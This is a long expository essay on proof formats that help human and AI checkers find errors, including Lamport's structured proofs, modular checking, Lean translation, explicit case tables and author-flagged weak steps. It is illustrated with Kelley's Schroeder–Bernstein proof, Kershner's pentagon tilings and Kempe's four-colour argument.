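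Interviews gave a likely reason for the mixed results. Of 18 students who read a structured proof in person, 14 complained that it jumped around. Two said they had forgotten a Level 2 claim by the time a later passage referred to it and had to go back. One drew arrows from Level 1 statements to their Level 2 sub-proofs. Lamport's layout should cause less jumping around, because each sub-proof sits directly under its step. But on paper, as he acknowledged in 1993, a reader who wants the main steps has to skip over everything in between.

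In one experiment, a change of display did help people find errors. *Augmented Proof* (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for two-column geometry proofs, the school format with statements on the left and reasons on the right. The interface organised the proof around "diagram configuration schemas", which are familiar arrangements of lines and angles together with the facts associated with them. Secondary school students using it were significantly better at identifying and correcting mistakes than students with an ordinary two-column proof.

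The result is encouraging for Lamport's format, which he compares to two-column geometry, but it doesn't show that putting a reason next to every statement helps, because the comparison group already had those reasons. The grouping of related facts and the connection to the diagram must have helped the other students, and Lamport's format has no equivalent of the diagram. The published abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so it is hard to say how much the display helped.

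### Length and other objections

Structured proofs are longer than ordinary ones. Lamport's first structured version of Spivak's proof took up about 40% more space than the original, before he added the sub-proof for step 2. He argues that most of the extra length is detail the author should have worked out anyway, and that the shortest possible proof is one left to the reader as an exercise. He suggests writing a detailed version for the author, the referees and interested colleagues, then compressing its lower levels into short paragraphs for print.

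Hierarchical proofs suit readers who want an overview, who can skip the lower levels, but they help less with checking, which requires reading every level. Lamport describes this difficulty with one of his own papers. A referee called its long proofs tedious and complained that they didn't separate trivial manipulations from the surprising parts. The editor agreed to publish the proofs as an online appendix, but had to find another referee because none of the original reviewers had read them. The new referee read them and thought that the hierarchy might be the only way to make long proofs both detailed and readable.

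Other critics told Lamport that structured proofs look too complicated, or that they don't explain why a result is true. He answers that numbering and indentation don't add complexity to an argument, and that the author can put an informal sketch before the proof of any step. He considers all the objections he has heard emotional. That seems unfair to the referee who wanted the surprising parts to stand out. A uniform layout makes the crucial step look like the routine ones, and a checker with limited time needs to tell them apart.

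### Uneven depth

An author can follow every one of Lamport's rules and still hide a flaw by expanding the easy steps into many levels and giving the hard one a single line. A rewrite of Kelley's proof could use three levels of sub-proof to show that every point of A belongs to exactly one of A_E, A_O and A_I, and several more steps to show that the final function is one-to-one and onto if the three claims about f and g⁻¹ hold. It could then justify "f maps A_E onto B_O" with only the line "by the definition of ancestor". This version would look much more careful than Kelley's half page but would have the same error in the same place.

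This imbalance can arise unintentionally, because authors know how to expand the easy steps. The First Proof referees complained of the same imbalance in AI solutions that had no prescribed format.

A shallow step isn't suspicious in itself, since a single citation may settle it, but it matters more when more of the proof depends on it. Because every step names the facts it uses, a checker can trace the citations backwards from the final Q.E.D. Any branch the trace never reaches is unnecessary. Among the steps it does reach, the ones to examine are those that rest on one line and that the checker couldn't easily prove unaided. In the rewritten Kelley proof, most readers could supply the argument that the three sets cover A. If they try to supply the argument about A_E, they have to count ancestors, which leads them to the error.

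The author can spoil the trace by citing everything, as in "by steps 1 to 7". Mukherjee and colleagues' definition of a premise suggests testing a cited fact by removing it and seeing whether the step still follows. If it does, the citation is unnecessary.

A checker who finds a step with too little justification can ask the author for one more level of proof, or write it. The new statements should together imply the old one, and each should be easier to test. "f(a) has exactly one more ancestor than a" nearly restates the claim, but "a is not one of its own ancestors" is more basic and easier to test, and the example with one point in each set refutes it.

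A model can do this kind of expansion automatically. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a checker that splits any step it judges too coarse and accepts a proof only after it has written out and proved every piece. In a small test, it rejected all ten flawed research-level proofs, but also three of the eleven valid ones. The same model reading sentence by sentence, without listing each step's premises, caught nine of the ten flawed proofs and wrongly rejected two valid ones, so each method made three errors. Asking for another level of detail predictably produces more false alarms. Sun traces all three to conventions that specialists in the field take for granted and that the proofs therefore left unstated.

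## Explicit lemmas checked one at a time

In a hierarchical proof, a checker who opens one sub-proof still has to know which assumptions the author made further up. A module, by contrast, is a piece of a proof that contains its own premises, conclusion and argument, so a checker can judge it without reading the rest of the proof. Most lemmas are nearly modules, but they tend to leave out some premises, because mathematicians write "in this section, let S be a vector space" once and expect readers to remember it.

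As a module, Kelley's claim about ancestors would look like this:

- Premises: A and B have no points in common. The function f maps A into B, g maps B into A, and both are one-to-one. The ancestors of a point are all the points from which one can reach it by applying f and g in turn. The point a lies in A and has finitely many ancestors.
- Conclusion: f(a) has exactly one more ancestor than a.
- Argument: the ancestors of f(a) are a and the ancestors of a.

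The argument is true, but the conclusion follows only if a is not already one of its own ancestors, and the premises don't guarantee this. A checker who reads only these lines has few other places to look for an error.

### Modules and the links between them

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) built a format and a checking method on this idea. They call the format Pseudo-Formalization because it copies the structure of a Lean proof but stays in ordinary language, so authors can use it for research mathematics that Lean's libraries don't yet cover. However, a model has to judge each module, so a pass is not the guarantee it would be in Lean.

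Formally, module i is a triple (Pᵢ, cᵢ, πᵢ) of premises, conclusion and argument. Two graphs connect the modules.

The dependency graph has an arrow from module i to module j if the argument πᵢ uses the conclusion cⱼ. It must contain no loops, because a lemma that relies on itself through other lemmas is circular.

The inheritance graph has an arrow from module i to module j if module i inherits module j's premises. Each module may inherit from only one parent, so that it can't pick up two conflicting meanings of the same letter. It also inherits whatever its parent inherited, so πᵢ can use Pᵢ plus the premises of every module above it.

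The two graphs differ because a module can use a result without sharing its assumptions. In Kelley's proof, the main theorem depends on the modules "f maps A_E onto B_O" and "f maps A_I onto B_I". Both modules inherit from the theorem the premise that f and g are one-to-one. The A_E module adds the premise that a has an even number of ancestors. The A_I module doesn't inherit that premise, and neither does the counting module that the A_E module uses.

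For each module, the checker gathers the premises, assumes the conclusions that the module uses from other modules, and asks whether the argument proves the module's own conclusion. Wherever the argument uses another module, the checker also confirms that the argument has established that module's premises. If every module passes, the theorem follows, because the modules that use no others are sound, so the modules that use only those are sound too, and so on up to the theorem.

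Barkallah and colleagues also prove that each check can stay short. Suppose every premise list, conclusion and argument has at most L characters, and every chain of inheritance has at most D links. An argument can then name at most L other modules, since each name takes at least one character. One check therefore requires reading at most about L(L + D + 1) characters, however many modules the proof has. This should help because models become less accurate as their input grows, an effect known as context rot. But the theorem only limits the amount of reading, and it assumes that somebody has already cut the proof into short modules. The definition doesn't require this, since an author could satisfy it by putting an entire proof into one module.

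### From a proof to a verdict

The method has four stages, and an off-the-shelf model carries out each of them:

1. Translate. The model rewrites the proof as modules, under instructions not to add, drop or repair anything. A separate call compares the result with the original and sends back any discrepancies.
2. Check. A new call judges each module. It receives the full premises, the conclusion and the argument, along with the premises and conclusions of the modules that the argument uses, but not their proofs.
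3. Sort. A call that Barkallah and colleagues name the calibrator goes through the objections with the original proof at hand. It discards those that are trivial and those that only the rewriting caused. The user sets how strict it should be, since someone about to publish may want to hear about small slips that a competition grader would ignore.
4. Repeat and combine. The whole process runs several times, and the method rejects the proof if any run finds an error.

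The paper's worked example is an AI solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lemma 4.2 in the rewritten solution shows that a certain set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative. Lemma 5.1 later treats this as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The set {1, −2} meets the condition in Lemma 4.2, because it contains neither −1 nor 2, but its members have opposite signs.

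A reader of the original prose might remember only that an earlier lemma dealt with signs in S. The modular version puts the exact statement of Lemma 4.2 next to the argument that uses it, and the checker marked Lemma 5.1 as wrong. The mistake was in how Lemma 4.2 was used in Lemma 5.1, so checking Lemma 4.2 more carefully would not have revealed it.

### How many more errors it finds

On three benchmarks, Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one in which the same model reads the whole proof and lists its errors.

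Hard2Verify consists of 200 AI-written solutions to 80 olympiad and Putnam problems, with each of the 1,860 steps labeled correct or incorrect. The checker was GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026. After eight runs, both methods had caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per solution. On whole solutions, the modular method had a much higher detection rate, though its precision was not consistently better. Its runs cost $264, compared with $30 for the simpler method.

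The second benchmark is closer to a referee's work. It contains 100 research papers posted online, with 109 errors that the authors later corrected and mentioned in their revision notes. In one note, the author says that a lemma's proof is wrong and that nobody now knows whether the main result is true. The modular method caught more of the 109 errors than the simpler method for any given number of runs, and fewer of its objections matched no known error. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. Modular checking cost about a dollar per paper per run, ten times as much as the simpler method.

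These scores could be too high or too low. A report counted as correct if it named the right theorem or a passage inside it, even if it gave the wrong reason. But a report that matched nothing on the list counted as a false alarm, even though it may have identified a real error that the authors hadn't noticed. The advantage of modular checking still seems robust. On a subset of 35 papers, it held for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 tested, and it grew when the researchers gave credit only for naming exactly the right result.

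For the third benchmark, Barkallah and colleagues took solutions and referee reports from First Proof's second batch. They left out one of the four systems, whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept only the solutions on which all the referees agreed. That left 13 flawed proofs and 3 valid ones, with 24 distinct errors. This time the checker was GPT-5.5 with web search, and it had to explain each error as well as locate it. Results for a single run were:

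| Method | Share of the 24 errors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Modular checking | 66% | 77% |
| Reading the whole proof | 54% | 76% |

With more runs, modular checking reached 71%, while the simpler method barely improved. The simpler method was a strong baseline, since both methods included instructions to look up cited results and search for counterexamples.

The gap in a single run is about three errors. GPT-5.5 decided which reports matched the referees' findings, and when the researchers reviewed eight matches it had credited to the modular method, they disagreed with two. They don't report the same review for the other method, so some of the gap may come from generous scoring. Three valid proofs are far too few to estimate a false rejection rate. Dropping the solutions on which referees disagreed probably removed some of the subtler flaws, which would make both methods look better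 than they are.

### Rewriting, splitting and sorting

The modular method changes several things at once. To find out which of them matter, Barkallah and colleagues removed them one at a time on Hard2Verify:

| Version | Compared with one model reading the whole solution |
|---|---|
| Full method | Better |
| Full method without comparing the rewriting to the original | Better, slightly behind the full method |
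| One call reads the rewritten proof as a whole | Better, but behind the full method |
| One call per original step, with the whole solution in view and no rewriting | Finds fewer errors, raises fewer false alarms |
| One call per original step, with only the problem and that step in view | Far worse |
| Full method, with every objection accepted as real | Worse |

Rewriting the proof as modules helped even when nobody checked the modules separately, but checking the original steps separately without rewriting them did not help. That version, with one call per original step, needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to reach the detection rate that the ordinary method had after one call. The modular method used about as many calls per run, so the extra calls alone can't explain its gain. Writing out exact premises and statements seems to help by itself, and separate checking adds to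 the benefit.

Accepting every objection erased the whole gain. Hard2Verify's labeling may be part of the reason. It counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong step, but a module check assumes that earlier results are true, so the calibrator has to mark those dependent steps as wrong afterward.

The other reason, which applies to any benchmark, is that small false alarm rates compound across modules. Suppose a valid proof has 30 modules and the checker wrongly objects to 2% of valid modules. If its mistakes are independent, all 30 modules pass with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the checker rejects 45% of valid proofs. If it runs eight times independently and rejects a proof on any objection, fewer than 1% of valid proofs pass. To keep the false rejection rate at 5% with a single run, it would have to object to fewer than one valid module in 500.

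Mistakes are not independent, because an ambiguous sentence is likely to cause trouble in every run. The real rates should therefore be lower than these, but an unsorted list of objections is still a poor basis for a verdict. Such a list can also make a checker look better than it is. If one of the 30 modules is flawed and the checker always misses the flaw, it will still reject 44% of such proofs because of mistaken objections to the other 29.

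The checker in the Hard2Verify test had to put each objection into one of three classes: a gap that needs a substantial new argument, an omission that an expert wouldn't mind, or a wrong justification that a few lines would repair. In the First Proof test, the calibrator could dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage from the original that supplied the missing reasoning, not because it disagreed with the mathematics. That rule keeps real findings from being dismissed, along with false alarms that rest on bad mathematics.

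Some apparent false alarms point to real errors. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models check a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject it at the first objection. On 1,000 olympiad solutions with human grades, this raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66% to 82% and its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%. The researchers then read 20 of the supposedly false rejections. Ten identified critical errors that the human graders had missed, six identified minor errors, and four were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Sorting valid objections from invalid ones therefore matters most when the checker is weak, and a strong checker's objections are worth reviewing even when the benchmark labels the proof correct.

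### Can a checker do without the rest of the proof?

The main objection to modular checking is that a step may depend on information that is missing when it is checked in isolation, such as a definition two pages earlier or a convention of the field. The poor results with only one step in view support this, as do the three valid proofs that Sun's step-level checker rejected because they relied on unstated conventions. Some flaws also involve several modules, as when an author uses one symbol for two objects, and each module can still be consistent by itself.

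There is also evidence that the rest of the proof can mislead a checker. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a model writes a solution, another call grades it, and the writer revises it until the grader accepts it. A "cognitive well" is a wrong solution that both the writer and the grader rate as basically correct after many revisions. The paper cites an earlier system whose own grader gave full marks, five times each, to its solutions to 28 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems, though most of these solutions were completely wrong.

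Their remedy is to extract the claims that a solution depends on and give each claim and its negation, without the surrounding text, to fresh solvers as new problems. If a solver proves the negation, the system should abandon the approach. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, their system scored 55% on the 30 problems with this stage and 34.3% without it, even though the version without it had a generous computing budget for each problem. The score measures problem solving rather than error detection, and the stage also produces lemmas that help with the solution, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better grading. In one case, though, the version without this stage gave a completely wrong solution six marks out of seven and made no further progress.

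These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of context. To judge a step, a checker needs definitions, assumptions and the exact statements of earlier results, but not the author's assurances that the rest is routine. A good module leaves out those assurances, but if it also leaves out a premise, a valid argument will look flawed.

One compromise is to show the checker the whole proof but tell it to concentrate on one part. Huang and colleagues found that this could beat repeated readings of the whole proof using similar compute, though the results varied by benchmark. Barkallah and colleagues tried a similar method, with one call per step, and it caught fewer errors than an ordinary reading. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues counted verdicts on whole solutions and Barkallah and colleagues counted individual steps. It is still unclear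 when this approach works.

### Translating each step into Lean

Where Lean's libraries are adequate, a program can translate each step into Lean and check it much more reliably. It is hard to make sure that the program translates the author's steps as written, without improving them.

*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that maps which steps of a proof depend on which, turns each step into its own Lean lemma, and lets the automated prover use only the earlier steps that the author used. Without this restriction, the prover takes shortcuts. In a proof that odd squares leave remainder 1 when divided by 8, it skipped the second step and derived the third directly from the first. Such a shortcut is fine if the goal is any proof of the theorem, but it doesn't show whether the author's own inference holds.

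Kelley's proof shows why that matters. The Schroeder–Bernstein theorem is true, so a prover free to choose its own route could prove it without testing Kelley's claims. But "f maps A_E onto B_O" doesn't follow from the stated premises, so a prover required to establish it would fail. ProofFlow would then try to prove the negation, for which the example with one point in each set is enough.

On 184 undergraduate problems, ProofFlow scored 0.545 out of 1 on a measure that combines working code, faithful meaning and preserved structure. Translating the whole proof at once scored 0.123, and an earlier step-by-step method scored 0.072. Lean accepted every step in only 37.5% of the proofs. The main obstacle was translation, which failed on 39% of steps, while the prover failed on 6% and the system attributed 2% to errors in the original text. Some of those were real mistakes, including a claimed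 algebraic identity whose left side was three times its right side.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system on 137 linear algebra proofs by university students. Experts compared the students' steps with the Lean versions and found that the system had changed the meaning of 2% of the correct steps but 19% of the incorrect ones (22 of 117). In 12 cases, it had silently corrected an error, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when that meaning was wrong. For example, if a student left out a transpose and the sizes of two matrices no longer matched, Lean rejected the statement as meaningless. The system, which was set to keep revising until Lean accepted the code, then put the transpose back.

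LeanSide also marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error. Sometimes the student hadn't declared the size of a matrix, which a human reader would have inferred. In other cases the prover couldn't handle an unusual but valid approach.

A lighter option is to formalise single inferences. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why a computer program works, then turned key steps into logical implications for an automatic solver to check. One explanation relied on the assumption that j must equal m + 1 when a loop ends with j > m. The solver rejected this implication, since j could be larger. Formalising single steps avoids many failures unrelated to the reasoning, but the method suits program loops, whose conditions are mostly simple arithmetic.

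### How a flaw could still get through

The easiest way to game the format is to put the hard part of the proof into a lemma and call it standard. Every module that uses the lemma can then pass, because the checker takes its conclusion as given, so the checker has to catch the problem when checking the lemma itself. If the lemma has no argument, the checker should accept it only if the checker can supply the missing reasoning by routine means. If the argument is a citation, the checker should find the original theorem and go through its conditions one at a time. In the First Proof test, a citation that the checker couldn't confirm counted as an error. But Abouzaid and colleagues report that the harnesses in the second batch tried to check their own citations and still got many wrong.

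The instructions in that test also let the checker accept background facts that any expert would grant without a citation, as long as they weren't the crux of the argument. A hard claim might get through if it were confidently labeled as standard. In LeanSide, the only wrong step that passed after a faithful translation passed because the system had classified it as a repetition of a known fact, and the system doesn't verify those. A label such as "known" or "standard" should therefore never exempt a module from checking.

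An author can also prove a weak lemma and use it as a strong one, as in the olympiad solution. Checking the lemma's proof won't reveal this, so the checker has to compare the lemma's exact statement, including its premises, with each later use. Suppose Kelley had noticed the trouble with his counting module and added the premise that a is not one of its own ancestors. The counting module would then be valid, but the A_E module would apply it to every point of A_E without showing that the new premise holds. A checker who looked only at the lemma's conclusion would miss this.

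If the author has changed the problem statement, the proof will establish the wrong theorem even if every module is correct. For the First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that compares the original problem with the theorem the modules prove, looking for extra assumptions, missing cases and weaker conclusions.

The remaining danger is that the rewriter may repair a flawed argument, which could leave the calibrator no objection to review. Distorting a valid argument is less serious, because the checker will probably object and the calibrator can go back to the original and dismiss the objection. In Kelley's proof, a rewriter might replace "the number of ancestors of a" with "the number of steps one can trace back from a". This sounds like a paraphrase but has the same effect as Ayala-Rincón and Silva's repair, because on a cycle one can trace back forever. The checker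 would then correctly accept the rewritten proof and miss the flaw in Kelley's.

Only a comparison with the original text can catch this. In the First Proof test, one check searched each module for added arguments, changed definitions, and claims that had become stronger or weaker. Another compared the whole rewriting with the original for problems such as a missing definition or an "almost every" that had become "every". This test used a single rewriting for all runs, so a silent repair would have affected all of them. In the other two tests, the rewriter had three or five attempts to pass the comparison, and the method then used the last version even if it still failed.

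On Hard2Verify, skipping the comparison cut the cost by about a quarter and made the results only slightly worse, so harmful rewritings may have been uncommon there. The LeanSide figures are a reason for caution, because they suggest that unfaithful translations are more common at incorrect steps, where they do the most damage.

A model that sees both the original statement and its Lean translation may notice a discrepancy and excuse it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by using two agents. One sees only the Lean statement and its definitions, with all comments removed, and puts them into plain English. The other compares the English with the original. The method also tests the statement numerically and checks that the finished proof is not vacuous, as it would be if the premises contradicted each other. LeanSide also translates Lean code back into English without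 access to the student's text. When students compared this English with what they had meant, they agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps.

An author who writes in modules from the start leaves nothing to translate, and Barkallah and colleagues propose training models to do so.

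## Explicit lists of cases

A checker who reviews a proof module by module can judge only the modules the author wrote. If the author overlooked a case, no module covers it, so every module may be correct even though the proof is incomplete.

A proof by cases must establish that the list of cases covers every possibility and that the argument in each case is sound. The first requirement, exhaustiveness, needs its own proof. For example, an author might show that n² + n is always even by treating even n and odd n separately. Both calculations could be correct, and the result would still depend on every whole number being even or odd. This is familiar enough to leave unproved, but in harder problems proving exhaustiveness can be most of the work.

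The remedy is to require every proof by cases to start with a table of the cases. Each row gives the exact condition that defines a case and a pointer to its argument. The author then proves that everything the theorem covers meets at least one of the conditions. Lamport's Q.E.D. rule already requires that proof, but the table also puts the conditions side by side, so a checker can test coverage without reading the case arguments. The table also makes unstated restrictions easier to notice. For example, an author who divides an equation by x has started a case with the condition x ≠ 0, and a table with only that row clearly omits x = 0.

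### The pentagons that Kershner missed

A long-standing problem in geometry was to list the convex pentagons that tile the plane, so that identical copies cover it without gaps or overlaps. A polygon is convex if all its corners point outwards. Regular pentagons don't tile, but some irregular ones do. In 1918 Karl Reinhardt found five types, each defined by conditions on the sides and angles. Kershner recalls in *On Paving the Plane* that everyone in the field thought this list was probably complete. In 1968 he added three more types and announced that there were no others.

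Kershner's theorem already had half of the required format. It gave the exact conditions for all eight types, and a drawing of each tiling made it easy to confirm that the conditions work. But Kershner left out the proof of exhaustiveness because it "would require a rather large book". At least one reader took the announcement for a proof. After a writer in *The Mathematical Gazette* asked whether there were other possibilities, a letter headed *Tessellations with Pentagons* referred the writer to Kershner's theorems, "which are demonstrated in the article".

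After Martin Gardner described Kershner's result in *Scientific American* in 1975, readers soon found more types of pentagon that tile. Quanta Magazine's *Pentagon Tiling Proof Solves Century-Old Math Problem* (2017) reports that Richard James, a computer programmer, found one, and Marjorie Rice, who had only a high school education in mathematics, found four. Another type was found in 1985 and a fifteenth in 2015, so Kershner's list of eight valid types had omitted seven.

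A silent assumption that tiles meet edge to edge, so that neighbours always share a whole side, can't fully explain what Kershner missed. In *Can You Pave the Plane with Identical Tiles?*, Zong infers from James's discovery that Kershner made this assumption, but one of the types Rice found does tile edge to edge, and Kershner missed it anyway. Kershner's list also includes a pentagon with one side as long as two others combined, and in its tiling the long side lies against the two short ones. Because Kershner's paper contains no hint of his method, readers had no steps to check and still can't tell which one failed.

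Rao (2017), in *Exhaustive search of convex pentagons which tile the plane*, proved with a computer's help that the fifteen known types are the only ones. The proof separates the argument that the list of cases is complete from the work on each case. It first allows for both kinds of point where tiles meet, those where the corners of several tiles fill 360° and those where they fill 180° along the side of another tile.

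Every tile has one of each of its five corners, so all five must appear equally often across the plane. This rules out most combinations of meeting points. For example, if corner 1 outnumbered corner 2 at some kinds of meeting point and was never outnumbered by it at the others, the tiling would use more of corner 1 than of corner 2, which is impossible. The argument doesn't cover kinds of meeting point so rare that they don't affect the average, so Rao first shows that any pentagon that tiles the plane can do so without them.

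A search lasting about 40 seconds found that only 371 sets of angle conditions survive. Another program then took each set and tried to build a tiling one tile at a time. Every attempt either failed or led to one of 24 types. Fifteen were the known types, four were special cases of them, and five matched no real pentagon.

### Kempe's two swaps

The four-colour theorem is that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that listed every case but had a mistake in one of them. Sipka gives a modern version in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*. Kempe removes a country X that has at most five neighbours, colours the rest of the map, and then looks for a colour for X.

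The list is exhaustive because every map has such a country. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each junction. Each country with k borders gets a score of 6 − k. The scores add up to 12 by Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of countries, borders and junctions. At least one country must therefore have a positive score, and so at most five borders.

If X's neighbours use three colours or fewer, a colour is left for X. Otherwise Kempe swaps colours. Suppose X has four neighbours, A, B, C and D in order, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. A belongs to a region made up of every country that can be reached from it through red and green countries alone. Swapping red and green throughout this region leaves the map correctly coloured, since every country next to it is blue or yellow.

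If C is outside the region, the swap turns A green and frees red for X. If C is inside it, a red–green chain runs from A to C and, together with X, forms a ring with B on one side and D on the other. No blue–yellow chain can cross the ring, so Kempe can swap blue and yellow in B's region without affecting D. This frees blue for X.

With five neighbours in four colours, one colour appears twice. Say that A, B, C, D and E are red, blue, yellow, green and blue. If no red–yellow chain links A to C, or no red–green chain links A to D, one swap frees red. If both chains exist, Kempe has to remove both blues:

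- The chain from A to C cuts B off from D, so swapping blue and green in B's region turns B green and leaves D alone.
- The chain from A to D cuts E off from C, so swapping blue and yellow in E's region turns E yellow and leaves C alone.

Each swap is valid alone, but the two together can fail. B's region may contain a green country Y that borders a yellow country Z in E's region. If Kempe swaps the colors in both regions, Y and Z both turn blue. Doing the swaps one after the other doesn't help, because once Y is blue it joins the blue–yellow region containing Z and E, and that region may now reach C. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails in this way. The map refutes this step of the proof, though the theorem is true.

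The error had stood for eleven years, although the mathematician William Story had read the paper before publication and even simplified parts of it, according to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*. Sipka suggests two reasons: Kempe wrote almost entirely in prose, and none of his 16 diagrams applied the argument to a map of any complexity. In the required format, his cases would look like this:

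| Condition | How X gets a colour |
|---|---|
| Neighbours use at most three colours | A colour is already free |
| Four neighbours, four colours | One swap |
| Five neighbours, four colours, at least one of the two chains missing | One swap |
| Five neighbours, four colours, both chains present | Two swaps |

The table doesn't show the clash, but only the last row needs two swaps, so a checker with limited time would know to focus on that row.

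Later work on the problem gave the two claims separate names. As Wilson explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, a set of configurations is "unavoidable" if every map contains at least one of them, and a configuration is "reducible" if any colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it. A proof needs an unavoidable set of reducible configurations. Kempe's set was unavoidable, but he had not shown that a country with five borders is reducible.

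A failed case can be split into finer ones, but the new list must then be proved exhaustive. In 1904 Paul Wernicke replaced Kempe's country with five borders by two configurations: two such countries side by side, or one next to a country with six borders. Wilson proves that this list is complete with a method that Heinrich Heesch devised later. Suppose that a map contains neither configuration and no country with fewer than five borders. Each country with five borders has a score of 1, and all its neighbours have at least seven borders, so their scores are negative. Now move a fifth of a point from each country with five borders to each of its neighbours, which leaves it with zero. A country with seven borders starts at −1, so it would need to receive points from six neighbours to end above zero. But then two of those six would be side by side, which the assumption excludes. Larger countries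 can't get above zero either. The total would therefore be zero or less, which is a contradiction because moving points between countries leaves the total at 12.

Kelley's list was complete too, since the number of ancestors is always even, odd or infinite. If a referee had demanded a proof that the list was complete, Kelley could have given a correct one in a line, but his claim about the even case would still have been false.

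### Cases that nobody needed

A checker looking for missing cases will sometimes report one the proof doesn't need. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared the results with the proofs in Heath's English translation. An AI judge saw both proofs of each proposition and had to decide, among other things, whether the AI proof covered every required case, either separately or through a general argument.

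Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,395 proofs. The judge and a separate audit of the geometry flagged 29 as wrong. Two experts confirmed 26 of these errors, so precision was 90%. The three false alarms all concerned Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. The statements the model had to prove mentioned only square numbers, but Heath's proofs also dealt with cubes, so the judge reported the cubes as a missing case.

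The precision for missing cases alone could be much lower than 90%, because Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 26 real errors were missing cases. The experts were also co-authors of the study and saw the judge's analysis of each error, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The figures don't give a detection rate either. The experts reviewed only 18 of the proofs that the judge had passed, and all 18 took a different route from Heath's.

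The judge mistakenly took its list of required cases from another proof. Two proofs of the same theorem can need different cases. For example, an author who never divides by x may not need a separate case for x = 0. The required cases should come from the theorem's statement and the steps in the proof under review.

### Filling in the table without doing the work

The easiest way to get around a mandatory list is to argue one case and write "the others are similar". Sometimes this is true. Rao's search produced 3,495 sets of angle conditions, and he reduced them to 371 by keeping one from each group that differed only by rotating or reflecting the pentagon. An author who writes "similar" should likewise name the substitution that turns one case into the other, and the checker should carry it out. No relabelling turns Kempe's analysis of four neighbours into his analysis of five, because only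 the case with five neighbours has a repeated colour, yet the mathematics website Theorem of the Day describes the two analyses as having the same structure.

A row for "all other cases" makes any list exhaustive. Kershner could have added a ninth row, "every other convex pentagon, none of which tiles", but all the difficulty would then have been in proving that none of them tiles. A checker can test a catch-all row by negating the conditions of all the other rows to work out what it contains, then seeing whether the argument for the row assumes anything beyond those negations. An argument about "every other pentagon" that considers only edge-to-edge tilings would fail this test.

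An author can also hide a bad case in a list that is too long to read. Long lists are sometimes unavoidable. In 1968 Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple proved the four-colour theorem for maps with up to 40 countries, but they had so many special cases that they deposited the details in a library at Yale instead of publishing them. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's full proof in 1976 used a computer to verify 1,834 configurations. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) reports that the proof contained relatively minor errors, which Appel and Haken corrected in a 1989 book.

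Spot checks are a poor defence against a few flawed cases in a long list. Haken once reduced the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in topology, to 200 cases and settled all but two. If a less honest author had bluffed through those two, a referee who checked ten of the 200 cases at random would have had a 90% chance of missing both, and one who checked half would still have had a 25% chance. It is much safer to state the conditions precisely enough for a program to check every case, especially if somebody else writes a second program. Thomas Hales wrote one for the more important half of Rao's proof, according to Quanta Magazine.

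### A second list

A plausible list makes it harder to think of what is missing, as the history of the pentagons suggests. To counter this, the checker lists the kinds of object the theorem covers before seeing the author's list, working only from the statement and definitions. The checker's list includes awkward objects such as zero, the empty set, equal values and anything that repeats. The checker then looks for each object in the author's table. If one has no row, the checker looks for an argument elsewhere in the proof that covers it, and reports a missing case only if there is none.

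Rice did something similar, though she knew of Kershner's list. She worked out for herself how the corners of pentagons could meet at a point, went through more than sixty cases, and found four types that Kershner had missed, but her own list still missed two. Since omissions can remain even after a second list is made, the author still has to prove that the list is exhaustive.

The counter-check can expose a flaw even when the author's list is complete. In Kelley's theorem, a checker might list four outcomes of tracing a point's ancestors: the trail stops in A, stops in B, continues forever through new points, or goes round a cycle. Kelley's list has no separate case for cycles, so the checker has to work out where they belong, and doing so leads directly to the false claim about A_E.

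## Requiring the author to flag the weakest steps

A complete list of cases shows a checker what to read but not where to start. The author may have some idea. The remedy is to require a few weak-step flags in every proof, marking the steps the author considers most likely to be wrong, each with a sentence on what could be false. Kelley, for example, could have marked "f maps A_E onto B_O" and added "assumes that no point is its own ancestor".

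Authors can express doubt in other ways, but these don't do the same job:

- Overall confidence, such as "I am 90% sure of this proof", doesn't tell the checker where to look.
- Abstaining, which means handing in nothing, saves the checker's time but also withholds whatever was right.
- Admitting a known defect, such as "I could not prove Lemma 3", reports a gap that the author has already found. Five of the rejected solutions in First Proof's second batch did this by describing their results as partial. A flag goes on a step that the author still believes.

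Flags are also relative. An author who is 99% sure of every step still has to name the ones it trusts least.

The requirement assumes that the author has some idea where it might be wrong, that it will reveal this, and that the checker does better by looking there first.

### Forty steps and time for eight

Suppose a proof has 40 steps, one of them is wrong, and the checker has time to examine eight. If the checker picks the eight at random and would recognise the error on reaching it, the chance of catching it is 20%.

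Now suppose the author flags four steps. The checker examines those and four others, chosen at random from the remaining 36. If the flags cover the error with probability c, the checker catches it with probability

c + (1 − c) × 4/36.

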